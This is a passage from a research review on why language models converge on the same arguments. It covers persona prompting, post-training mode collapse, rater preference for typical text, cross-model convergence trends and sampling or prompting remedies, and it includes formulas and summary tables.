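| Different personas, same model | 80% | 45% | 44% |
| Same persona, different models | 60% | 30% | 65% |

In this example, changing the persona adds 70 percentage points to the differences in style and 25 to those in conclusion, but only 4 to those in reasons. Changing the model adds 25 points to the differences in reasons. The 44% in the middle row is weak evidence of independent reasoning, because reruns of a single persona already reach 40%. In their reasons, these personas would be one model repeating itself, even though they sound different and often take different sides. If different personas had given different reasons in 75% of pairs, they would look much more like separate reasoners.

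The reruns need the same temperature as the other runs. At temperatures near zero, reruns hardly differ, so even a trivial persona effect looks large. Rewording each description while keeping the person the same also helps. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes such a design, with ten reruns per question and, separately, 30 prompts that combine three tones with ten wordings of the persona. If rewording a description changes the answers as much as describing a different person does, the effect has little to do with who the persona is.

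### Results from reruns, personas and models

Personas change models' conclusions on moral questions. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer a standard 30-item moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered every item ten times as each of 100 personas. The standard deviation between the personas' average ratings ranged from about 0.66 to 1.04, depending on the model. The standard deviation between reruns of the same persona was about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.30 for the least stable models. Ratings therefore varied more between personas than between reruns in every model, though the temperature of 0.1 kept the reruns unusually close together.

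Experiments that also vary the model give very different estimates of how much the prompt matters, largely because they measure different things. *Stable Personas* (2026) covers ratings of how strongly a model expressed its assigned persona. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) covers creative work under different prompts, a broader category than personas. The table gives the share of variance that each factor explained.

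| Measure | Persona or prompt | Model | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the persona, rated by observers | 89.5% | 2.6% | 7.2% |
| Originality of creative work | 36.4% | 40.9% | 10.6% |
| Quantity of creative output | 4.2% | 51.3% | 33.7% |

Unsurprisingly, the persona prompt is the main influence on how strongly the persona comes across. The other two rows are more relevant to someone looking for new ideas, and in those the choice of model explains more of the variation than the prompt does.

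The choice of model also strongly affects wording. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network with five models and 43 personas, and rotated the personas among the models. A simple classifier, using the words and letter sequences in a post, identified the model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. Guessing would give about 20% and 2.3%, so both were detectable. They also averaged the posts for each combination of model and persona. For 92% of combinations, the most similar other one had the same model and a different persona. That comparison somewhat favors the model, since each combination has up to 42 others with the same model and only four with the same persona.

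Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, came closer to testing reasons. Three models labeled 500 social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and listed the words in each post that justified the label. They did this as 21 personas, each with one attribute, such as an age, a religion or a political view. Yang and colleagues measured agreement between personas on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

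With Mistral Medium, the political personas' agreement on labels was only 0.57, while other groups of personas scored between 0.83 and 0.89. Their agreement on the justifying words was 0.75, close to the other groups' 0.78 to 0.83. The political personas apparently reached different verdicts while pointing to much the same evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the figures for words leave out posts that people had labeled normal. A list of words also doesn't fully capture a reason, since two people can object to the same word on different grounds.

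The personas also changed the style of the models' step-by-step reasoning. All three models wrote much more readable text as the persona without formal education than as the one with higher education. After reasoning about one post, the right-wing persona called it "normal" and the left-wing persona called it "offensive". Yang and colleagues call such reasoning stereotypical, but a few examples can't show how often its content changed along with its style.

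None of these experiments makes all three comparisons for arguments on contested questions. The arguments in the essays that models wrote as assigned newspaper contributors can be compared, but there is no matching figure for plain reruns.

### How much of the human range personas cover

Even if each persona changes the answer, a large group of personas may be less varied than a group of people. Xiao and colleagues tested this with 1,144 personas and eight models, most of them fairly small. Each persona completed a 44-item personality questionnaire, rated 131 moral dilemmas from 1 to 5 and wrote three self-introductions. Only the questionnaire had a human reference group, which consisted of 2,058 Americans.

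They treated each completed questionnaire as a point in a space with 44 dimensions and took three measurements. Coverage is the share of the human range that the personas reach. Around each person's point, the researchers drew a sphere just large enough to include a set number of that person's nearest neighbors, and counted the spheres with at least one persona inside. Uniformity shows whether the personas spread out or bunch together:

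H = U / (U + W)

Here U is the total distance from randomly placed points to the nearest persona, and W is the total distance from an equal number of personas to their nearest neighbors. H is about 0.5 when personas are scattered randomly. When they bunch together, W is small and H approaches 1.

Complexity is an estimate of the number of independent ways in which the answers vary. Doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbors within reach if the points lie along a line, and quadruples it if they fill a flat surface. The rate of growth therefore indicates the number of dimensions.

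| Group | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Qwen3-4B had the best coverage but only half the human complexity. Most answers from MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, were unlike those of any real person in the reference group, though it would look the most varied if one ignored coverage. CoSER-Llama-8B, which its developers trained further on literary characters, chose the neutral rating 83.7% of the time. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity grew only a little and the bunching got worse.

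Some of the bunching may come from the profiles. Each one set a persona to low, neutral or high on the same five traits that the questionnaire measures, so a model that follows its instructions will tend to produce clumps. In the models that followed the profiles most closely, the "high" and "low" groups were 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations apart. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with ordinary differences between human groups, where 2 would count as huge. A fairer comparison would sort people by the trait itself, and the top and bottom thirds of a bell curve are about 4 standard deviations apart. The models still exaggerated the differences between high and low groups, but by less than the original contrast suggests.

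The results for moral dilemmas were almost the reverse. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most collapsed model on personality, had the highest complexity (45.3) and used the five ratings almost equally often. Qwen3-4B had the lowest complexity (15.1), and all its personas gave the same rating on 17 of the 131 dilemmas.

High variety on the dilemmas doesn't necessarily indicate varied moral reasoning, however, because the answers were single numbers and a model that picked them at random would also score high. A persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's ratings, perhaps partly because the prompt told every persona to judge as an impartial observer. Xiao and colleagues didn't separate the effect of persona from chance on the dilemmas, but they did for the self-introductions, by comparing three from each persona. For MiniMax-M2-Her, 83% of the variation in linguistic features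 came from differences between texts by the same persona. For Qwen3-4B the figure was about half, but its texts followed a rigid template.

### Longer descriptions

Adding detail to persona prompts can make the personas more alike, as Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* They began with age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and background. At each stage, they averaged a model's internal activity over each persona's answers to a fixed set of questions and measured the distances between these averages. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell from 14.38 for the simplest personas to 5.90 for the most detailed. Length alone didn't seem to explain the drop, because distances didn't fall steadily when the researchers expanded descriptions of the same attributes to more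 than 2,000 tokens.

Distances inside a model are only indirect evidence about its answers, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues also took pairs of demographic groups that disagreed strongly in human surveys and checked whether the matching personas disagreed too. The correlations between human and model disagreement ranged from −0.37 for GPT-4o on the appeal of websites to 0.30 for a small Qwen model on political opinions. Using only pairs with strong disagreement tends to weaken a correlation, but it doesn't easily explain negative ones. In a separate test of predicting whether marketing emails would do well, simple age-and-gender personas were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 58.6% for detailed customer profiles.

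Yao's experiment suggests that adding detail to a persona often does not increase variety and only sometimes reduces it. Yao prompted seven models with descriptions of the same 20 people at four levels of detail and asked them 100 open-ended questions on subjects such as religion and economic systems. A language model then extracted the individual opinions from each answer, and Yao measured how far apart they were. One sentence about a person's job produced most of the gain in variety on most models. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location reduced variety on three models, and adding education, income, religion and politics made almost no further difference. A life story of about 150 words slightly increased variety on all seven.

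Yao suggests that a job title leads the model to draw on a broad range of material, while a list of demographic facts narrows that material to a stereotype. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that combining education with gender kept personas relatively distinct, whereas adding income or political identity often made them more alike.

### Opinions that fit together too neatly

Personas can also give a false picture of how opinions are related. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, on 52 attitude questions. They measured how much of the variation a single dimension explained and how strongly the answers depended on one another. By both measures, the personas' opinions were much more tightly linked than people's.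 The models overemphasized the main dimension of disagreement and left out secondary ones.

Barrie and Cerina then accounted for the personas' demographic traits, which weakened the links between views far more for models than for people. A person's views on taxes and immigration may be related for reasons that no demographic profile captures, such as a family experience or a favorite newspaper. In the models, much of the relationship comes from the profile. The simulated philosophers whose views followed too closely from their specialisms are another example.

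Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how closely answers follow the profile. They built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions the participants had also answered. The attributes in the profile explained 19.2% of the variance in people's answers. In the models' answers, the variance explained by the profile equalled 61.7% of that same human variance for Gemini and 46.8% for GPT-5-mini. The human answers varied along almost ten effective dimensions, while each model's answers varied along about five.

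Reruns restored little of the missing variety, adding only 12% as much variation as people show beyond what their profiles explain. A persona's answers correlated more strongly with the typical answer for its profile (0.59 and 0.55 for the two models) than real people's answers did (0.44). The persona's answers had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers.

The profile changed the models' answers a great deal, far more than rerunning did, but it worked through a few cues, especially personal values and whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. A hundred such personas may therefore take several positions and still leave out people who combine opinions in unexpected ways.

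The effect isn't always this strong. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared two open models with American survey data in more than 70,000 cases. Personas changed the answers to most questions very little and did not clearly improve overall accuracy. The kind of question may partly explain this. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that personas help models predict answers to questions on which people vary widely, while prompts without a persona do better where people mostly agree. Contested questions belong to the first group, so they are among the more promising uses for personas.

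### What personas bring out

Yao's results are the best evidence that personas add new opinions, not only new wording. Yao extracted only claims that someone could agree or disagree with, leaving out descriptions of the persona, factual statements and pleasantries. Answers from the most detailed personas contained 204 opinions per question, compared with 338 for answers without a persona. But when Yao drew equal numbers of opinions from each set, the personas' opinions fell into 13% to 61% more categories, depending on the model. The increase was statistically significant in six of the seven models.

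The categories came from clustering embeddings, so some of the gain may reflect subject matter. A teacher's worry about AI in classrooms and an accountant's worry about AI in offices could count as separate opinions even if the argument is the same. Yao had people judge whether short or longer personas gave broader answers, but not whether either gave broader answers than no persona.

Yao also found that different groups of five personas produced largely different categories of opinion, although going from five personas to 20 hardly increased the average distance between opinions. This result and the finding in *The Chameleon's Limit* that extra personas didn't help can both hold, because a larger group can add new opinions while its answers remain about as similar on average, just as more reruns can turn up a rare argument without changing the usual proportions. Yao's personas also answered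 in free text, which leaves far more room for new material than a five-point scale.

A persona can change the content of an argument more directly. In an example from *What's the Difference?* (2025), a conservative persona's answers to opinion questions argued for traditional roles and taking responsibility, while an open-minded persona's answers described the issues as complex and multifaceted. However, the conservative persona's description already mentioned valuing tradition, so the model may only have been repeating it. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports that some traits change both a persona's initial position on a moral dilemma and the outcome of a debate about it.

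Expert personas can bring out relevant considerations that the default answer omits. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took real requests in which users had assigned a role, such as a cardiologist writing a guideline for heart failure, and ran each one with and without the role. A judge model scored both versions on the same checklist, which it had drawn up without seeing the role. Part of the checklist covered expert depth, including trade-offs and unusual cases. On that part, scores rose by 18 to 20 percentage points in four Qwen models, 10.5 in Gemini 3 Flash and 7.7 in GPT-5.4. They rose by only 1.0 in Llama 3.3 70B and didn't improve in Claude Sonnet 4.6, perhaps because its default answers were already detailed. (Whether a less obvious choice of persona, such as a poet, brings out more is a matter for the ways of prompting.)

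The roles also reduced compliance with explicit instructions, such as word limits and required formats, by 17 to 30 points in all eight models. Some of the apparent variety between personas in a batch of essays could therefore come from answers that ignored part of the task.

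## Why the same arguments come back

Researchers have proposed four reasons why models repeat familiar arguments even when they are rerun or given personas. Developers train their models on overlapping text, they reward answers that raters like, raters like familiar text, and some developers deliberately give their assistant a consistent character. These causes can all operate at once, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

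### Overlapping text

Large models learn mostly from text on the public web, so they should all be likely to produce arguments that are common there. The leading developers rarely publish their training text, which makes the overlap hard to measure directly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers counted how often each American state's name occurs in RedPajama, an open collection of training text, and asked Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet to list the states with a probability for each. The model's probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies in RedPajama. Anthropic didn't compile that collection, so separately gathered bodies of text seem to contain similar proportions.

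But when the researchers simply asked for a state, California and Texas came up repeatedly. So overlapping text may explain why different models rank answers in a similar order, but not why they give the top answers so much more often than the rest.

Developers can also post-train different models on the same text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Much post-training text now comes from other models. If two developers train on answers from the same model, both of their models may repeat the arguments that model gives most often.

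### What rewards do to the probabilities

In post-training on ratings, a developer often adjusts the language model to earn high scores from a reward model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure toward a single answer comes from the goal of maximizing average reward. Developers usually counter it with a penalty for leaving the original model. Training then looks for the probabilities π that maximize

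average reward − β × Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability for answer *y*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That requires r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], where r(y) is the reward, to have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

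π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two consequences from this formula. Answers with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities, so a rare answer stays rare even if it is as good as the common one. When rewards differ, the ratio of the answers' probabilities changes exponentially with the difference. If β is 0.1 and argument D in the four-argument model earns 0.3 more than the others, its weight is multiplied by e³, or about 20, and its share of answers rises from 5% to 51%. A small but consistent preference among raters can therefore change which arguments a model gives most often.

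Zhang and colleagues add the assumption that raters reward typical text for its own sake. They write the reward as the answer's true merit plus α times the logarithm of its original probability:

r(y) = merit(y) + α ln π₀(y)

Substituting this into the formula produces a factor of exp(α ln π₀(y)/β), which equals π₀(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π₀(y) already there gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(merit(y)/β)

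Among answers of equal merit, only the first factor matters. Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, which strengthens common answers at the expense of rare ones. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the four-argument model changes as follows:

| Argument | Original probability | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.005 |

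The effective number of arguments falls from 2.5 to about 1.35. The chance that a batch of a hundred runs includes D falls from 99.4% to about 38%. For a single choice like this one, halving the temperature has the same effect.

The algebra holds for complete texts, but one argument can appear in many wordings. Suppose A's probability of 0.70 is split evenly among 70 wordings and B's 0.15 among five. Squaring the probability of each wording makes A about 1.6 times as likely as B, down from 4.7 times. The table is exact only if every argument has the same number of equally likely wordings. In general, sharpening also favors arguments with a standard phrasing.

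### Raters who prefer familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and trust what is easy to read. To see whether this affects ratings of models' answers, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate scores for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and measured the probability that two models without post-training assigned to each answer.

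The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, which means that moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of getting the higher score by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4, rather than people, supplied the ratings in one of those four datasets.

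These results support the idea that raters prefer typical text, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more probable answer may also be clearer or better organized, which would give raters good reason to prefer it. Some of the measured α could therefore reflect quality that the correctness score misses.

These estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula for the power, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a 300-token answer and a β of 0.1, an α of 0.57 gives a power of 6.7 before correcting for this difference and 1.02 after. Even a power of 1.02 can matter, because the probabilities of two long texts may differ by many orders of magnitude. The data support the direction of the effect, but the power of 2 is only an illustration.

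Automatic raters may add to the effect. The evaluators that Kim and colleagues tried on newspaper essays mostly favored common arguments, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that models used as judges prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes which text it prefers as a judge. If so, judge models get little of their preference for predictable text from post-training.

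### Losses before any ratings

Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, before they use ratings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the effect of each stage in Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose intermediate versions are public. Across 15 tasks, each version answered every prompt 16 times. The table shows how much each stage changed the average distance between the answers' embeddings, as a percentage of the distance for the base model, which had only learned to predict text.

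| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity while learning to imitate examples from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from the Think model after this stage and then trained on examples from more sources. This restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, which suggests that the range of examples matters as well as the training method.

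Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in poems by Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, then to 10.8% after training on preferences. The first drop was larger in percentage points and came before the model was trained on any ratings, so raters' preferences can't explain it directly. They might have contributed indirectly if the example answers came from models already trained on ratings.

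Some of the diversity that disappears is no loss, because base models often give wrong or incoherent answers, and these count as diversity. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of errors from narrowing among correct answers. Narrowing accounted for 83% of the decline in diversity on a test of following instructions, 57 to 64% in mathematics, and under 10% on one programming test. The same calculation isn't possible for contested questions, because they have no agreed list of correct answers.

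On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested and value-laden topics, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity. Yet a classifier still rated its answers to the same prompt as contradicting one another more than they agreed, which was not true of the Instruct version's answers. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different stances or incoherence. Embedding-based measures can therefore overstate how far a model has settled on one view.

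### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that this training often improves accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes this kind of narrowing to training that reinforces the first successful solution and stops exploring alternatives.

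The Olmo results are more mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct version lost 37% of the base model's diversity during reinforcement learning. But Think became slightly more varied at this stage on most tasks, and RL-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, stayed close to the base model's diversity. RL-Zero was also much less capable, solving about 50 to 61% of the GSM8K problems compared with 93% for Think, so it may have kept its diversity partly because training had changed it less.

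When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think model answer without writing out its reasoning first, its answers were less accurate but no more varied on almost every task, so the loss of diversity was already in the model's weights.

No program can check an answer about free will, so this kind of training doesn't directly reward one argument over another. Any effect on contested questions would have to carry over from mathematics and code, and these experiments don't test whether it does.

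### Aligned models and conceptual diversity

Another way to isolate the effect of ratings is to compare versions of a model trained with and without them. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, NAACL 2025) does this with five pairs of models, each model having about seven billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on ratings, which came from AI in four pairs and from people in the fifth. Murthy and colleagues call these models "aligned".

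In the first task, models named the color they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". There were 150 simulated people, and each answered twice. As with reruns of a persona, this separates variation within a person from variation between people. The score for each word was the average of

|difference within a person − difference between people| / √2

If two colors from the same person typically differ by 10 units and two colors from different people differ by 30, the score is about 14. Real people scored 15.82 on average, and every model scored well below that. Alignment lowered the score by a further 0.495.

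The second task was to judge which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. A statistical model then estimated the probability that the simulated people held more than one concept of each. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment lowered the probability for simulated people by 0.079 on average, and most models did not reproduce the human tendency to disagree more about politicians than about animals. The Gemma pair did not fit the general pattern in parts of both tasks.

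The two results support the idea that alignment narrows models' output, but the effect on colors is only about 3% of the human score. Even without alignment training, the models lacked most of the human variety. The color result also comes from small models and may not hold for current models writing essays.

### Which topics gain and lose

Diversity scores don't show which ideas disappear. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared the solutions to climate change proposed by base and post-trained models from eight families. Each model answered 64 differently worded prompts, such as one asking for the best concrete approach in a sentence, 50 times each. A language model extracted keywords from the answers, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics.

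Post-training made renewable energy and energy efficiency more prominent and reduced mentions of nuclear energy, social and political approaches, and alternative economic systems. In large post-trained models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were 44.7 times those in the smaller base models. Peter and colleagues describe the large models as 44.7 times more likely to mention it, but this treats odds as probabilities. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers (an invented figure), the large model would mention it in about 83%. The comparison also mixes the effect of size with that of post-training.

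A second test, on poverty and homelessness, showed a similar narrowing. The average distance between keywords fell from 0.71 to 0.59. The odds of mentioning universal basic income rose about 27-fold and those of mentioning retraining workers 11-fold, while the odds of mentioning reforms to landlords' practices fell by a factor of about 22. Universal basic income is a very familiar answer to questions about poverty, which fits a preference for typical text. It is also a bold proposal, so post-training doesn't simply favor inoffensive ideas.

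Some of the shift may come from better compliance with the prompt. Base models tend to continue a text rather than follow an instruction. One base model's sample answer was a long sentence about social transformation and economic justice, while the post-trained version recommended renewable energy and carbon capture, which is closer to a concrete approach. The prompts therefore somewhat favored technical solutions.

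Later training can also increase variety. ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, kept more of the range than the general post-trained models did. In Parikh's one-word census, DeepSeek's v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, while the later v3.2 did so in seven. Parikh attributes the difference to training after the base model.

### A consistent character

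Deliberate character training is the most speculative of the four explanations. A policy on contested subjects, such as the one in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, could make every run handle a question the same way. But there seems to be no experiment that trains the same model with and without a chosen character and then counts the arguments each version gives.

In their NAACL study, Murthy and colleagues speculate that models may show too little disagreement about politicians because developers pay special attention to political subjects in alignment. But the same result could come from ordinary ratings.

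Differences between models' habits are easier to measure. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on 25 features of their answers. They scored each feature on a scale where 1 means that different models are as alike as repeated runs of one model, and 0 means that they are no more alike than random pairs of answers. Overall similarity, measured with embeddings, scored 0.905, but how answers opened scored 0.115 and how they closed scored 0.101. So each model has recognizable habits, though these could come from its example answers as easily as from a character its developer designed.

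### Causes that models share

Overlap in training text can explain why models from different companies tend to give the same argument, but it does little by itself to explain why one model repeats that argument in nearly every run. Base models learn from the same kind of text, and their answers are much more varied. Sharpening, which concentrates a model's answers on fewer arguments, explains the repetition within a model. It makes different models agree only if the same argument was already the most likely one in each, or if their raters have the same preferences.

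Shared tastes can lead models that started with different favorites to the same one. Suppose a second model starts by giving the four arguments probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, so B is its favorite. Its raters find the arguments familiar in the first model's proportions of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. If α again equals β, multiplying the two sets of numbers and rescaling gives about 0.71, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.02. A is now the favorite in both models.

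Qiu and colleagues found some direct evidence that models converge during post-training. They compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 at matching stages. The embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after training on example answers, 0.172 after training on preferences, and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. However, both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so shared post-training data may explain part of the convergence.

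Training on example answers from the same few models can make each model's answers less varied and different models' answers more alike. The character a developer chooses mainly explains consistency within that developer's models. It could explain agreement between different companies' models only where the companies want similar things, such as balance on political questions.

### Trends from 2023 to 2026

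If these causes are getting stronger, newer models should be more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), a Duke University study, Patel, Crossman and colleagues queried 69 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and all but one gave usable answers. The models answered the 100 open-ended requests from the Artificial Hivemind study and listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects. The researchers divided the releases into nine successive periods and measured the embedding distance between answers from different companies' models in each period.

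For the unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For the open-ended requests, which are closer to contested questions, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The direction was the same in all 1,000 reruns of the analysis with different selections of models. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study doesn't measure how similar one model's repeated answers are. It also can't separate the effects of shared data, common training methods and training on other models' answers.

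This finding is compatible with that of Wright and colleagues, who found more varied factual claims in newer models from most families. They measured the range of claims within one model, whereas Patel and colleagues measured the distance between models. If two models used to give two facts each, all different, and now give the same ten, each model has become more varied even though the two have become more alike.

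Results from Qiu and colleagues complicate both trends. They followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026, collecting at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 prompts. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, in line with the Duke result. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance between models rose by 9.6%. In a test with 90 pairs of answers, sentence matching tracked people's judgments of similar meaning better (a correlation of 0.606) than embeddings (0.417). So newer models may be converging on general themes while differing more in the specific points they make.

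The sentence measure is weakened by differences in length between models' answers, which grew by 31.5% over the same period, because a short answer can't match every sentence of a long one. Model size may also affect the trends. Parikh found that newer models gave more conventional one-word answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and unusualness. Comparing small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships weakened the correlation to −0.12, which is indistinguishable from chance.

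For someone running many instances of one model, the trend within models matters more. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, 22 features changed significantly, and repeated answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of them. Wright and colleagues found a wider range of facts, but both findings can hold because Wright and colleagues varied the wording of their requests, while Qiu and colleagues repeated identical prompts. A newer model may be able to produce more facts overall but use a narrower range of them when it gets the same question repeatedly.

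## Prompting for different arguments

Users control the sampling settings, the wording of the prompt, the text given to each run and the choice of models, though they can't undo a model's training. Most tests of these remedies have used stories, jokes or metaphors. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to contested questions: Kim and colleagues' essay study and Yao's comparison of several remedies on 100 opinion questions.

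### Temperature and cutoffs

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities at every token, but an essay's argument may depend on only a few tokens, so much of the extra randomness goes into wording. When Yao raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, the opinions in seven models' answers barely moved further apart.

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the model's next-token probabilities. They stopped a model partway through an answer, tried many of the possible next tokens, let the model continue from each one, and had a judge model decide whether the result was valid. A few valid tokens held most of the probability. Many others ranked far lower, among tokens that led to nonsense. Raising the temperature makes both kinds of low-ranked token more likely, so the text may become incoherent before the rare valid options become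 common. The concentration can be extreme even in current models. GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when the researchers asked for a random city.

Other settings cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. When valid and invalid tokens are mixed in the ranking, any cutoff will drop some valid tokens, keep some invalid ones, or both. The losses multiply over a long text. As a made-up example, if a cutoff keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of 20 positions, only about 12% of the valid texts remain possible. Larger models did only slightly better on this test.

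### The dispute over min-p

Min-p sampling adjusts its cutoff to the model's confidence by keeping every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, it drops tokens with probabilities below 0.06 when the top token has a probability of 0.6, but only those below 0.005 when the top token has a probability of 0.05. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen et al., 2024), which introduced the method, reported better quality and diversity than top-p, especially at high temperatures.

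In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed the evidence for min-p and did not find the advantage the original study reported. That study had left out human ratings of ordinary temperature sampling, a third of all the ratings collected. Min-p was significantly better than the other samplers in five of 12 separate comparisons, and in only one after a correction for the number of tests. The original study had instead pooled all the settings, including one that put top-p at a disadvantage.

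Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second human study, which they took as confirmation. In the reanalysis, min-p led only in conditions where it was rated lower than it was in others. Someone who wanted the best mix of quality and diversity would have no reason to choose those conditions.

This dispute affects the Artificial Hivemind study, which tried min-p as a remedy and, when the answers stayed much alike, concluded that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampler with no demonstrated benefit shows nothing about other remedies. The objection is sound, but the two critiques share two authors, so they aren't independent assessments. They also don't prove that min-p never adds variety. Still, the findings of Banayeeanzade and colleagues give a general reason not to expect much from any sampler that works by dropping the lowest-ranked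 tokens.

### Six ways to ask for a metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested a remedy that the Hivemind study had not, which was to reword the prompt. Fifteen models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote metaphors about 12 topics, including time, love, food and the Internet. The plain prompt was "Write a metaphor about" the topic. The five alternatives

- asked for a creative metaphor;
- asked for an original, memorable one that avoided clichés;
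- asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain;
- told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery;
- told it to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach.

Each model answered every version 50 times per topic, for 54,000 answers in all. The researchers chose the wordings in advance and did not tune them to the results.

The comparison used three embedding measures: the average distance between answers and two estimates of how many dimensions the answers varied along. Each was calculated within models, between the models' average answers, and for all the answers pooled. Over 12 topics, this gave 108 comparisons between each rewording and the plain prompt, and each rewording scored higher in 80% to 92% of them. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the average distance among pooled answers from 0.341 to 0.443 and one of the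 dimension estimates from 13.8 to 44.8. Longer answers can't explain this, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

The gain in distance came from answers by the same model moving further apart. The average answers of different models moved slightly closer together under four of the five rewordings.

To see whether the answers contained new ideas, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 label the core idea in each of 100 answers per topic for the plain prompt and two of the rewordings. They did this twice, with different samples.

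| | Plain prompt | Poet | Avoid the usual approach |
|---|---|---|---|
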